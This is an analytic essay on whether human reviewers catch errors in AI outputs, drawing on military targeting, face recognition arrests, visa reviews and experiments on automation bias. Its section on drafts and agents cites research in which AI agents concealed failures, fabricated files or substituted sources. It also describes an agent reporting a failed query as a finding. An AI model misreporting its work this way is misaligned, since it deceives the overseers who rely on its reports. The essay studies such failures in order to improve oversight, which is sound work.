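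Senior officers were also poorly placed to catch what analysts had missed. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from software or from a person. One former official doubted that the people writing them always knew. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had also cut Arabic specialists, although an internal audit found that some of its language software misinterpreted slang. For example, Hamas members used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and early software could not distinguish the two meanings.

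Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Human approval adds to that appearance because every approved name looks like someone's individual judgement, whether or not anyone exercised it.

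### Arrests after face matches

American police who use face recognition usually have far more time than B. had. An officer submits a picture of a suspect, often a still from a security camera, and the software searches a database for similar faces. Police departments commonly tell officers that a match is only a lead and that they need other evidence before arresting anyone.

Many officers have not followed that rule. Biometric Update summarised a press investigation of police records from 40 departments. Seventeen departments provided too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate matches. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people after a software match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. These figures count departments, so they do not show what share of arrests lacked corroboration, but they suggest that the problem extended beyond a few careless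 detectives.

Officers in the known wrongful arrests failed to check alibis and ignored obvious physical differences. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, a difference the officers could have noticed without understanding the algorithm.

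Even when officers look for corroboration, the evidence they find may not be independent of the software's match. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, explains that police often put the face from a facial recognition search into a photo lineup with five other people and show it to a witness. The software returned that face because it looks like the culprit, so an honest witness is likely to choose it too. The witness's choice then seems to confirm the match, but both may rest on the same resemblance.

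That appears to have happened to a Florida man named Dillon, whose lawsuit Biometric Update covers in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The ACLU says that police in Jacksonville Beach ran "grainy surveillance photos" through facial recognition software, and obtained an arrest warrant using only the match and a restaurant employee's choice from a lineup. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. A search of licence plate scans did not find his car near the scene. Months passed between the warrant and his arrest in August 2024, so haste is not an obvious excuse. Checking where he had been might have cleared him, while comparing the two faces again would have helped little.

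No official count exists of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. In January 2025, the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* repeated the Washington Post's figure of at least eight and noted that limited disclosure rules hide the full extent. The Federation of American Scientists put the number at nine or more as of March 2026. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen. It says one woman lost her job because of her arrest, and that the authorities released her far from home with no phone or money after dropping the charges. A dozen is best read as a minimum, because the tallies omit anyone who pleads guilty or whose lawyer never learns that police used the software.

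The number of searches behind these arrests is mostly unknown, but some figures exist for Detroit. Biometric Update reports that the city's police ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, and that one of the 100 led to Woodruff's arrest. Three known misidentifications in the city led to arrests, all of Black people. Searches fell further in 2024 after the department tightened its rules. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but the drop does not show whether officers became better at checking matches.

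### Student visas

In 2025 the US government tried to deport foreign students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. Several officials reviewed each case, and a trial that July made some of their paperwork public. These reviews concern contextual labels more directly than the police arrests do, because the government had to decide whether someone's speech amounted to support for terrorism or antisemitism. It is less clear whether software influenced those decisions.

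The flags came largely from outside the government. Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified that many names came from Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that publishes profiles of activists. According to First Amendment Watch, he also testified that a "Tiger Team" of analysts received as many as 5,000 names and wrote reports on about 200 people who had potentially broken US law. The Harvard Crimson put the number of reports at more than 100.

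By Hatch's figures, the analysts wrote reports on about one name in 25. This is at most weak evidence that reviewers screened out bad flags. In testimony quoted by the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the academics' associations that sued, Hatch said that analysts wrote a report when they had "relevant information and activities". That does not show how many of the remaining names they investigated thoroughly, or whether the people in the reports were more dangerous than the rest.

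The report on Bader Khan Suri, a Georgetown academic, suggests what kinds of information counted as relevant. According to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, it covered his research and teaching, linked to his university web page, and included third parties' allegations that he had spread "Hamas propaganda". An analyst could quote all of this accurately without establishing whether the allegations were true.

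The analysts' reports went to Andre Watson, who led ICE's national security investigations division. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Watson referred some of them to the State Department, where officials recommended action. The Institute also lists the documents that the court released in January 2026, and their dates show how quickly five cases moved through these offices in March 2025.

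| Person | Analysts' report | Referral to the State Department | State Department memo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahmoud Khalil | 6 March | 7 March | 8 March |
| Yunseo Chung | 6 March | 7 March | 8 March |
| Bader Khan Suri | 10 March | 14 March | 15 March |
| Mohsen Mahdawi | 12 March | 14 March | 15 March |
| Rümeysa Öztürk | 17 March | 21 March | 21 March |

In every case, the State Department's memo is dated the same day as the referral or the day after. Officials may have started work before the formal letter arrived, but the schedule left little time to investigate independently. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that the referral letters largely repeated unverified allegations from the analysts' reports. If so, each office signed off without adding evidence, and an allegation from a website could end up looking like a conclusion several officials had reached.

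The standard they applied was also vague. Another government witness, Smith, said that nonviolent protest would not be a problem but that officials would see it in a "negative light" if the protesters supported terrorism. Nobody asked her to define terrorism. Two careful reviewers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same post without violating a clear rule. The judge ruled against the government in September 2025 and issued an order on remedies in January 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute has since published a notice of cross-appeal, so the litigation continues.

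The claim that AI selected people for visa revocation still rests on the press reports about Catch and Revoke that Privacy International cites. A released State Department cable is titled "Catch and Revoke", which confirms the programme's name. The title also refers to timely processing of "visa systems messages", which could mean automated alerts but does not establish that AI judged anyone's speech. Hatch testified that many of the names came from a website instead. It is still unknown whether software helped search or rank people's posts.

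### Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US missile struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the strike killed an estimated 120 children. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information. The case concerned a place rather than a label attached to a person, but it shows that a reviewer can notice an error and still fail to prevent the harm.

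Later reporting suggests there was at least one other missed opportunity. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify outdated intelligence again (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that working from old imagery was common, but that the image an officer first receives is "just the start" of the work.

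The role of AI is disputed. The military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which included Anthropic's Claude model. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

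No official findings have yet settled the matter. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited press reports in March that a preliminary military inquiry held the US responsible and blamed outdated data. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released findings. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon still had not done so by 26 November.

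US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes could help find old data. But if CNN's sources are right, the existing software had already warned officials. In that case, more warnings will help only if someone must resolve them before a strike can proceed.

### Careless reviewers and bad rules

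These failures call for different remedies. The face recognition arrests are the strongest evidence that individual officers relied too heavily on the technology. Officers generally had the time, the authority and an instruction to investigate further, and checking an alibi or noticing that a suspect was pregnant could have prevented some arrests. Their supervisors share responsibility, since many departments let officers make arrests without independent evidence.

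A more sceptical reviewer would have made less difference with Lavender. To correct most of its mistakes, B. would have needed different evidence, more time and permission to slow down while his superiors were demanding more targets. Listening more carefully to a man's voice would not have been enough. In the visa cases, the analysts' instructions led them to look for damaging information about people who were already on a list. In Minab, according to the published accounts, the person closest to the evidence noticed the problem but the organisation lost the information, a failure that training analysts to resist automation bias would not have fixed.

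Giving reviewers more freedom to overrule the software also carries risks, because people under pressure can dismiss a correct output as well as accept a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

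The documented successes are much less vivid. The screening of EU air passengers is probably the best public evidence that routine review corrects errors, at least in identity matches. Successful reviews of contextual labels are harder to find. When an analyst works out that a suspicious contact is only a mechanic, the analyst closes the file, and the mechanic has no reason to sue or call a journalist.

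Public cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often reviewers catch a wrong label. Arrests and bombings attract attention, so public cases overrepresent serious failures. Secrecy hides other failures from everyone outside the agency, including the people wrongly labelled. These two distortions work in opposite directions, and nobody outside the agency knows which is larger.

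## How can review be designed so that the reviewer checks the output?

The officers who used Lavender checked what their superiors told them to check, with the screen and time they had. An agency can design review differently by deciding in advance which flags go to a person, what that person sees first, and how much work it takes to disagree with the software. Researchers have tested most of these choices in experiments, mainly with members of the public.

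### Which cases should reach a person?

Reviewers have limited attention, so an agency could let software decide the cases where its confidence is high and give people the doubtful ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this idea in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They asked American adults whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned the answer after each statement.

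The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its scores so that about 70% of the statements it scored at 70% were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had followed the AI on every statement (73.3%). Where the AI was undecided, at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added something. But where the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had simply followed it. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it was certain was true than on one where it was undecided.

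People checked less and still under-used the AI, apparently because they put too much faith in their own impressions. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. Earlier research found the opposite pattern in professional radiologists, who judged their own abilities accurately but gave the AI too little weight. Trained analysts might resemble either group.

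In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five arrangements.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide every case | No AI score | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | The AI's exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three simplified scores | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | No score for the individual case | 74.7% |
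| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The AI's exact score | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the cases between people and software. Showing people the AI's score for the uncertain cases added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Human review adds less accuracy as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, would get 86.4% of the statements right on its own if it could search the web. The best division of statements between people and the AI would send people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. If people saw Sol's scores and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83%. The predictions for Sol assume that people would respond to its scores as the 2024 participants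 responded to GPT-4o's.

### Confident and wrong about a person

The fact-checking policy maximises the share of correct answers and treats every error as equally bad, so it works badly in a search for rare people. In the earlier search for 100 people among 10 million, software that cleared everyone would be 99.999% accurate and find nobody. Fewer than 1% of the flags were correct, so if nothing else distinguished the flagged people, a calibrated system would be confident that each one was innocent. The policy would clear them all, including 90 of the people the agency was looking for.

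An agency therefore has to decide how many wrong flags it will accept to find one person, and how much weight to give the harm to someone wrongly flagged. The economists' method can accommodate other objectives, but only if someone can observe the outcomes. Calibration also requires known outcomes. Wikipedia statements can be checked against known answers, but an agency may never learn whether an "associate" was one. Without a sample of cases with known answers, it can't tell how often flags scored at 90% are correct.

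A confidence score that is calibrated overall can still be badly wrong for a particular group. Garage owners receive calls from many customers and pass on new phone numbers, so software might give high confidence scores to labels that are usually false for them. If software decided every high-confidence case, a person might never review the mechanic's file.

Research on courts is closer to decisions about individuals. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI in judicial decisions, reports that one group of judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study it describes, some of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm. The better judges seemed to pick out relevant signals from information the algorithm lacked. The worse ones were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address predicted little about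 misconduct. Whether review helps therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the cases. Courts also cannot tell whether some decisions were right, because they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

A safer division of labour would let software clear people without review, as it already does for almost everyone in a large dataset, and have auditors sample some of those decisions. A person would examine every flag, regardless of the software's confidence level, as the Court of Justice of the European Union requires for air passengers.

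In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops recorded the experts' opinions of each approach, so they do not show which one caught more errors.

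### Judging before seeing the label

A reviewer who sees the AI's label "associate of a suspect" before opening a file may look for evidence that supports it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to the first answer they see. One remedy is to ask reviewers for their own view before showing them the AI's output.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI's rating. The 150 participants, all from Spain, read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating from a fictitious AI, which contradicted the evidence in the third case. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged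 afterwards.

Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference could be chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 32 gave the right answer and only 10 adopted the AI's, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice left more people undecided than it persuaded. For the mechanic, an undecided reviewer might be enough to keep his file open.

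A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, produced a similar result. People who judged first gave better initial answers, but after seeing the AI's ratings, only about 30% of each group were right on all three cases the AI got wrong. People who judge first can also benefit less from good advice. In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's correct ratings before judging did better on those cases, although this difference did not reappear in the second.

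Agudo and colleagues cite earlier studies with more encouraging results. In one, people predicting how defendants would behave before trial were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing an algorithm's and another afterwards. The evidence as a whole supports asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the AI's output, but not relying on that first judgement to protect the final one from the AI's errors.

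Recording the analyst's view before showing the AI's label may be more dependable as a way to keep a record. If an analyst first writes "tradesman" and changes it to "associate" after seeing the label, the agency can send the file to someone else. Agudo and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor or a committee should settle such disagreements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends recording a view first, partly because it creates an audit trail.

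In intelligence work, hiding the label does not hide that the software flagged someone, since that is usually why the analyst has the file. An agency could mix in files the software did not flag, but analysts would then read about more uninvolved people. It could also ask the analyst a question that does not suggest an answer, such as "How do these two men know each other?", before revealing the label.

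### Evidence, scores and explanations

An analyst can answer that question independently only with independent evidence, such as a business register. But reviewers may not use evidence even when it is easy to reach. Beck and colleagues printed the rules for emissions figures at the bottom of every screen, and participants still missed most of the errors they could catch only by understanding those rules. In the fact-checking experiment, people clicked the search link for 36% of statements, and a confident AI made them less likely to click.

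Designers could therefore put the most informative record beside the label and ask the reviewer a question that only this record answers, such as what the man does for a living. This would be more intrusive and would widen access to sources that the agency may prefer to restrict.

A confidence score can help when a person must decide every case. In the fact-checking experiment, showing a score raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and a simplified score worked about as well. Participants saw a number, such as 57%, so the result may not apply to colours or phrases like "likely associate".

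Reviewers also need to know how reliable the score is. Catalonia's prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The system did not show officials the 18% figure. The 3.2% covers all ratings, including low ones that may have been right, so it does not measure how many mistakes officials accepted. Still, an official might hesitate to accept a high-risk rating if the screen showed that about four in five people with that rating did not reoffend. A similar notice for the mechanic's label would need figures for people in comparable jobs, where the agency has them.

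Explanations, which appeal to designers for the same reason, can make a wrong label more convincing. Suppose the software explains that the mechanic and the suspect exchanged 14 messages and that their phones were twice in the same place. Both facts are true, but both are normal when a man has his car repaired. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust and anchor users' judgments, and that users seldom study them closely. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which explanations had little overall effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations reduced performance even when the AI's advice was right.

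*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, was more hopeful, concluding that fairness explanations make decisions fairer. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which cannot separate sensible agreement from excessive agreement. An explanation designed to expose a particular fault may well help more than one that defends the output. For the mechanic's reviewer, the most useful line might be "no information on occupation", because it shows what the software could not take into account.

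### Time and a second reviewer

More time lets a reviewer look for evidence against a label, but does not ensure that they will. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they answered correctly or not. After adjusting for other differences between people, those who took longer on the task caught more wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Participants set their own pace, so the study offers little evidence about deadlines. The face-matching experiments are more relevant to deadlines, since people relied more on the software under time pressure.

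A fixed minimum review time is easy to enforce, but reviewers can easily evade it by leaving a file open while they do something else. It may work better to set the expected time by type of label and let reviewers put a case on hold, without penalty, while they request a missing record. This would lengthen the queue, so a real threat could wait longer for review.

Some cases may justify a second reviewer. The EU's AI Act will require two people to verify certain biometric matches separately, but the evidence that this helps is indirect. The students in Skitka's study did no better when a second person watched the same display. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestion can overstate the quality of their work, because the suggestion may have influenced both of them. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the software's label nor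 the first reviewer's decision, and should preferably have an additional source.

The agency also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer keeps 95% of correct flags and rejects 80% of wrong ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If both reviewers had to uphold a flag, 81 of the 90 correct flags and 400 of the 10,000 wrong flags in the earlier search would remain. If either could uphold it alone, nearly all the correct flags would remain, along with 3,600 wrong ones. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so requiring both to agree would remove fewer wrong flags than this. Since a second review doubles the reading of private files, an agency might reserve it for flags that could lead to action, such as a visa refusal.

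### The effort of saying no

Officials need another person to validate their decision only when they change a RisCanvi rating. This protects inmates and the public from careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easier choice, which may be one reason officials disagreed so rarely.

The emissions experiment suggests how such a rule works. Having to supply a corrected figure made participants more reluctant to say no, whether or not "no" was the right answer.

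An agency can use the same effect in the other direction. The Court of Justice allows staff to pass on a passenger's name only if they have a positive reason for suspicion, so a screen could require the reviewer to write that reason before upholding a flag, but only a short note to clear one. Tired analysts might then clear people who deserved attention, or paste in a stock reason. Requiring similar effort for both choices would be more neutral, and is probably the better default where a missed threat and a wrong label are both serious.

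Pressure from managers can undo any of these designs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an output, and that employers remove productivity goals that discourage scrutiny. Even with a better screen, B. would have found it hard to say no because superiors were demanding more targets.

### Drafts and agents

A language model's draft contains no single label to hide or reject. The earlier summary describing the mechanic as "a man in regular contact with a terrorist finance suspect" was accurate in every sentence but left out the garage. A reviewer who starts from that wording will probably ask how dangerous the man is before asking what he does.

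The analyst could counter this by listing, before opening the draft, what a fair account would have to cover. For the mechanic, the list might include his occupation, any innocent reason for the message and anything in the intercept that is hard to hear. The analyst would then check the draft against the list as well as its sources. The software could help by showing which records it retrieved but did not use, which searches found nothing, and which passages it wrote. A second model could draft the most plausible innocent account, although it might overlook the same records. These measures would slow the analyst down, which removes part of the reason for using a model.

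Agents make omissions harder to find because they act many times before they report. Suppose an agent has to find out who the mechanic is. Its query to the business register fails, but it carries on and writes "no legitimate connection found". The reviewer sees this as a finding, with no sign that the query failed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, fabricated files or substituted other sources for ones they could not reach. They argue that reviewing the final output cannot reliably catch such errors.

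Reading every step is rarely practical because agents produce records faster than people can read them. If an agent repeatedly stops to ask permission, its user may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to the requests. Even experts take shortcuts, and Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

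A recommended design limits what an agent may do without approval and groups related steps so that a person can judge them together. Auditors should also compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log. An intelligence agency could require approval before an agent opens a file on a new person, attaches a label or sends a report to another organisation. Software could confirm that each search finished and each cited record exists, leaving the analyst to decide what the records mean. Agencies can also plant known errors to test whether reviewers notice them.

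*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from other fields, including software development, and calls for further testing of its proposals. Each proposal also involves a compromise. A large batch can hide one bad step, while too many approval points bring back the fatigue they were meant to prevent. Reviewers may also resist, since early evidence suggests that people like a system less when it discourages over-reliance.

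### Can a review requirement make a bad system acceptable?

Better review design does not justify using a system that an agency should not be using at all. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that review requirements make agencies more likely to use such systems. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and rules for risk-assessment tools, and concluded from research on human-algorithm interaction that people cannot reliably carry out the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance, making faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame for errors to the staff who use them.

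The Department of Homeland Security's use of staff judgement to keep surveillance tools out of the high-impact class fits part of this argument.

Green would still allow government algorithms and human reviewers, but he wants an agency to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, whoever reviews the output. The justification would need public review and approval before the agency could start using the algorithm.

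One reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which agencies can change. Faas and colleagues describe an account by Sterz and others in which overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, control their own conduct, and are motivated to do the job properly. Lavender's reviewers often lacked the knowledge because the protocol did not require them to look at the intelligence behind a name. Staff who screen air passengers appear better able to recognise problems, at least with identity matches, and they discard most of the matches they see.

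Another reply is that removing people could be worse. The best fact-checking arrangement in 2024 still relied on people for nearly half of the statements and was more accurate than the AI alone. This argument weakens as models improve, as the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest, but only for tasks where someone can verify the answers. For the mechanic's label, it is difficult to show whether the analyst or the software is more accurate.

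Green accepts human oversight where there is evidence that it works, so neither reply defeats his central demand. The remaining dispute is over who has to produce that evidence, and Green has the better case. The agency chooses the software, the screen and the time allowed, and it holds the records that could show whether reviewers catch wrong labels. The mechanic has no control over those choices, does not hold the records, and may not know that the label exists.

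Public approval is harder to apply to intelligence work, because publishing exactly how software selects suspects would help them avoid detection. A judge or inspector with security clearance could examine the justification in private, but this wouldn't provide the democratic scrutiny Green wanted. An agency could still publish what kinds of labels its software assigns, at what stage a person reviews them, and how its reviewers performed in tests, without revealing whom it is looking for.

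## What do current professional standards ask of analysts?

If agencies must show that their reviewers can catch wrong labels, they might look for evidence in their professional standards. A standard can apply to a product, such as an intelligence report, to a training course, or to a person, but only a standard that requires testing the person can certify a reviewer. A report can follow every sourcing rule even if nobody has tested whether its author would notice a wrong label, and a course certificate may show only that someone attended.

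### What an American report must explain

The main American standard for analytic products is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which covers the 18 US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, introduced it in 2007 and rewrote it in 2015. *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA), reprints the directive's nine tradecraft standards. None of them mentions AI, but those on source quality, uncertainty and alternatives would apply to a report that called the mechanic an "associate of a suspect".

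Under the standard on source quality, a report must describe how good its "sources, data, and methodologies" are. The intercepted message is a source, but the analyst should treat the classifier's label as the output of a methodology. Martin distinguishes sensing (collecting information) from sense-making (processing it). A classifier does some of the sense-making, yet its label appears in the file next to phone numbers and dates, as if someone had collected it. A useful description would state that software assigned the label, which records the software used, and how often such labels are correct for people who deal with many customers.

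The directive does not specify who should measure that error rate, or what an analyst should write if nobody has measured it. Another of the nine standards requires a report to separate information from "analysts' assumptions and judgments". The phone contact is information, but "associate" is a judgement that software made before any analyst saw the file. An analyst who copies that label into a report without comment makes it look like either a fact or their own conclusion.

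Directive 206 adds rules on citing sources in analytic products that agencies circulate. These rules work less well when an analyst uses a language model's summary, because the analyst could cite the intercepts it links to without opening them. The citations would be accurate, but readers would probably assume that the analyst had read the intercepts.

ODNI partly addressed AI in December 2024 with a supplementary standard, 206-01. According to Federal News Network, it covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting, including output from classification models and generative AI. MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines* reports that ODNI issued the standard partly because AI was becoming more useful. However, the standard's title, as listed in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, limits it to publicly available information, commercially available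 information and open-source intelligence. An analyst who ran a classifier on the mechanic's public posts would have a citation rule to follow, but the rule would apparently not apply if the same classifier labelled his intercepted voice message, even though readers would have just as much need for a warning that the label came from AI.

### Putting a flag into words

The standard on uncertainty requires analysts to explain how likely their main judgements are to be true. Directive 203 provides a scale for this, on which "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. In the earlier search for 100 people among 10 million, precision before review was 0.9%, which is below the lowest band, and the better reviewers raised it only to about 15%. A report on one of the people still flagged should therefore describe a real link to a threat as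 "very unlikely", unless the analyst had found stronger evidence than usual.

Few analysts would want to write that about someone whose flag they had just upheld. If the software also showed a score of 90%, they would be tempted to write "very likely". But that score may not be calibrated for similar people, and the directive has no rule for converting a model's score into its own terms.

The word "confidence" can also be misunderstood. In Directive 203, it describes how sound the analyst considers the basis for a judgement, and analysts must not combine a confidence level with a likelihood in the same sentence. Software designers often use "confidence" for a model's score. An official who reads that the system matched two faces "with high confidence" could mistake that score for an analyst's assessment of the evidence.

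The British equivalent is the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a Cabinet Office post responsible for analytical standards across government. On that scale, 15% is "highly unlikely". The yardstick controls the wording of a conclusion whether the evidence came from an informant or a classifier, so it has the same limits as the American scale. PHIA also has a professional development framework, which sets out the skills that assessment staff should build as they advance. The framework is closer to a standard for analysts themselves, but it doesn't test whether they have those skills.

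### Alternatives, and the people in the margins

Under Directive 203, analysts must identify and assess plausible alternatives to their conclusions, especially when there is significant uncertainty. In the mechanic's case, the obvious alternative is that he repairs the suspect's car. An analyst who has only the phone records cannot rule this out and should say so. If a language model drafts the report, it may suggest instead that the mechanic is a courier rather than a financier, so the draft would discuss alternatives but omit the innocent one. The directive does not specify whether the analyst must think of alternatives independently. Software that checks drafts against the tradecraft standards, as the CIA's planned AI coworkers would, could more easily confirm that a draft discusses alternatives than detect that the innocent one is missing.

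The directive leaves a bigger gap for people who are not the main subject of a report. Its rules on uncertainty apply to major judgements, so they may not cover the mechanic, who might take up two sentences in a report about his customer. His label in the agency's database is not an analytic product, so it could stay there for years and feed into other software without anyone having to describe its source, its likelihood or the alternatives to it. The directive therefore offers little protection at the stage where software assigns most labels.

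### The 2026 standards for police analysts

IALEIA's standards are the most explicit about AI. The third edition, published in May 2026, extends them from policing to national security, defence and private intelligence work. Its contributors came from Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. Agencies can choose whether to follow the standards.

IALEIA expects analysts to show competence in five areas. The examples in the table apply each area to the mechanic's file.

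| Area | What IALEIA expects | What it could mean for the mechanic's reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analytical competence | Apply analytic approaches, manage uncertainty and use data-driven methods | Weigh the label against the possibility that he is a tradesman |
| Professional practice | Work ethically, lawfully and accountably | Open only the records needed to settle the question, and record why |
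| Communication and collaboration | Write clearly and consider cultural and cognitive diversity | Ask someone who speaks the dialect what the message means |
| Leadership and development | Reflect on one's own work and mentor others | Go back over labels that later proved wrong |
| Data and technical literacy | Use technology, automation and visualisation tools "responsibly" | Know what the classifier could not take into account |

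These descriptions are broad, and IALEIA sets no proficiency levels for them, so two supervisors could reasonably disagree about whether an analyst had used a tool responsibly.

The rules on AI take up only a few sentences. IALEIA accepts AI as a legitimate tool for sorting large amounts of data and finding links between people, provided there is human-in-the-loop oversight, documentation of the model's limitations and "attention to automation bias". Like the AI Act's similar rule on awareness of the bias, the last condition is unlikely to solve the problem through attention alone. In Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment, even instructions to ignore the algorithm did not prevent the bias.

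AI-assisted work must also have data provenance, a record of where data came from and how they have changed. For the mechanic, this record would show that software had transcribed and translated the message before another program labelled him. A reviewer could then see that the English text was not the original evidence. IALEIA also requires reproducibility but does not define it. A language model may write a different summary each time, so an agency would probably have to keep the instructions, the model version and the original draft if an auditor is to reconstruct what the analyst saw.

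Some of the most useful rules in the document do not concern AI. Analysts must verify all data, or have someone else verify them, before treating them as accurate. They should include any evidence they find that points to someone's innocence. If they learn after releasing a report that there were inaccuracies in how the information was collected, they should try to tell the recipients that the report has been withdrawn. Together, these rules would give the mechanic considerable protection, but following them would take a lot of work. An analyst with 20 seconds for each of 10,090 flags cannot verify the data behind them, so an agency that took the verification rule literally would have to hire more reviewers or use far fewer flags.

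IALEIA treats personal data mainly as a matter of law. Its standards require analysts to know the privacy and civil liberties rules that apply to them, protect information that identifies people, and follow "privacy-by-design principles", which means building privacy into a system from the start. The standards do not address how much of an innocent person's data a reviewer may read to clear them.

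### Courses and certificates

IALEIA recommends at least 40 hours of basic training. Its list of 25 topics includes critical thinking, privacy, data analytics and analytical tools, but not AI or automation bias. If a 40-hour course gave each topic equal time, an instructor would have 96 minutes to cover all analytical tools. After basic training, IALEIA recommends at least 16 hours of professional development a year, including training in reducing bias, but it does not specify automation bias.

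Certification comes closer to what a reviewer needs. IALEIA encourages analysts to seek it, and wants certification programmes to include proficiency testing and to reward competence rather than length of service. Its own programme combines work experience, training and a test. In the UK, the College of Policing accredits police analysts who have shown the required knowledge and proficiency. IALEIA does not indicate whether either scheme asks candidates to judge an AI output. If a scheme does not, an analyst could pass it without showing that they can catch a wrong label.

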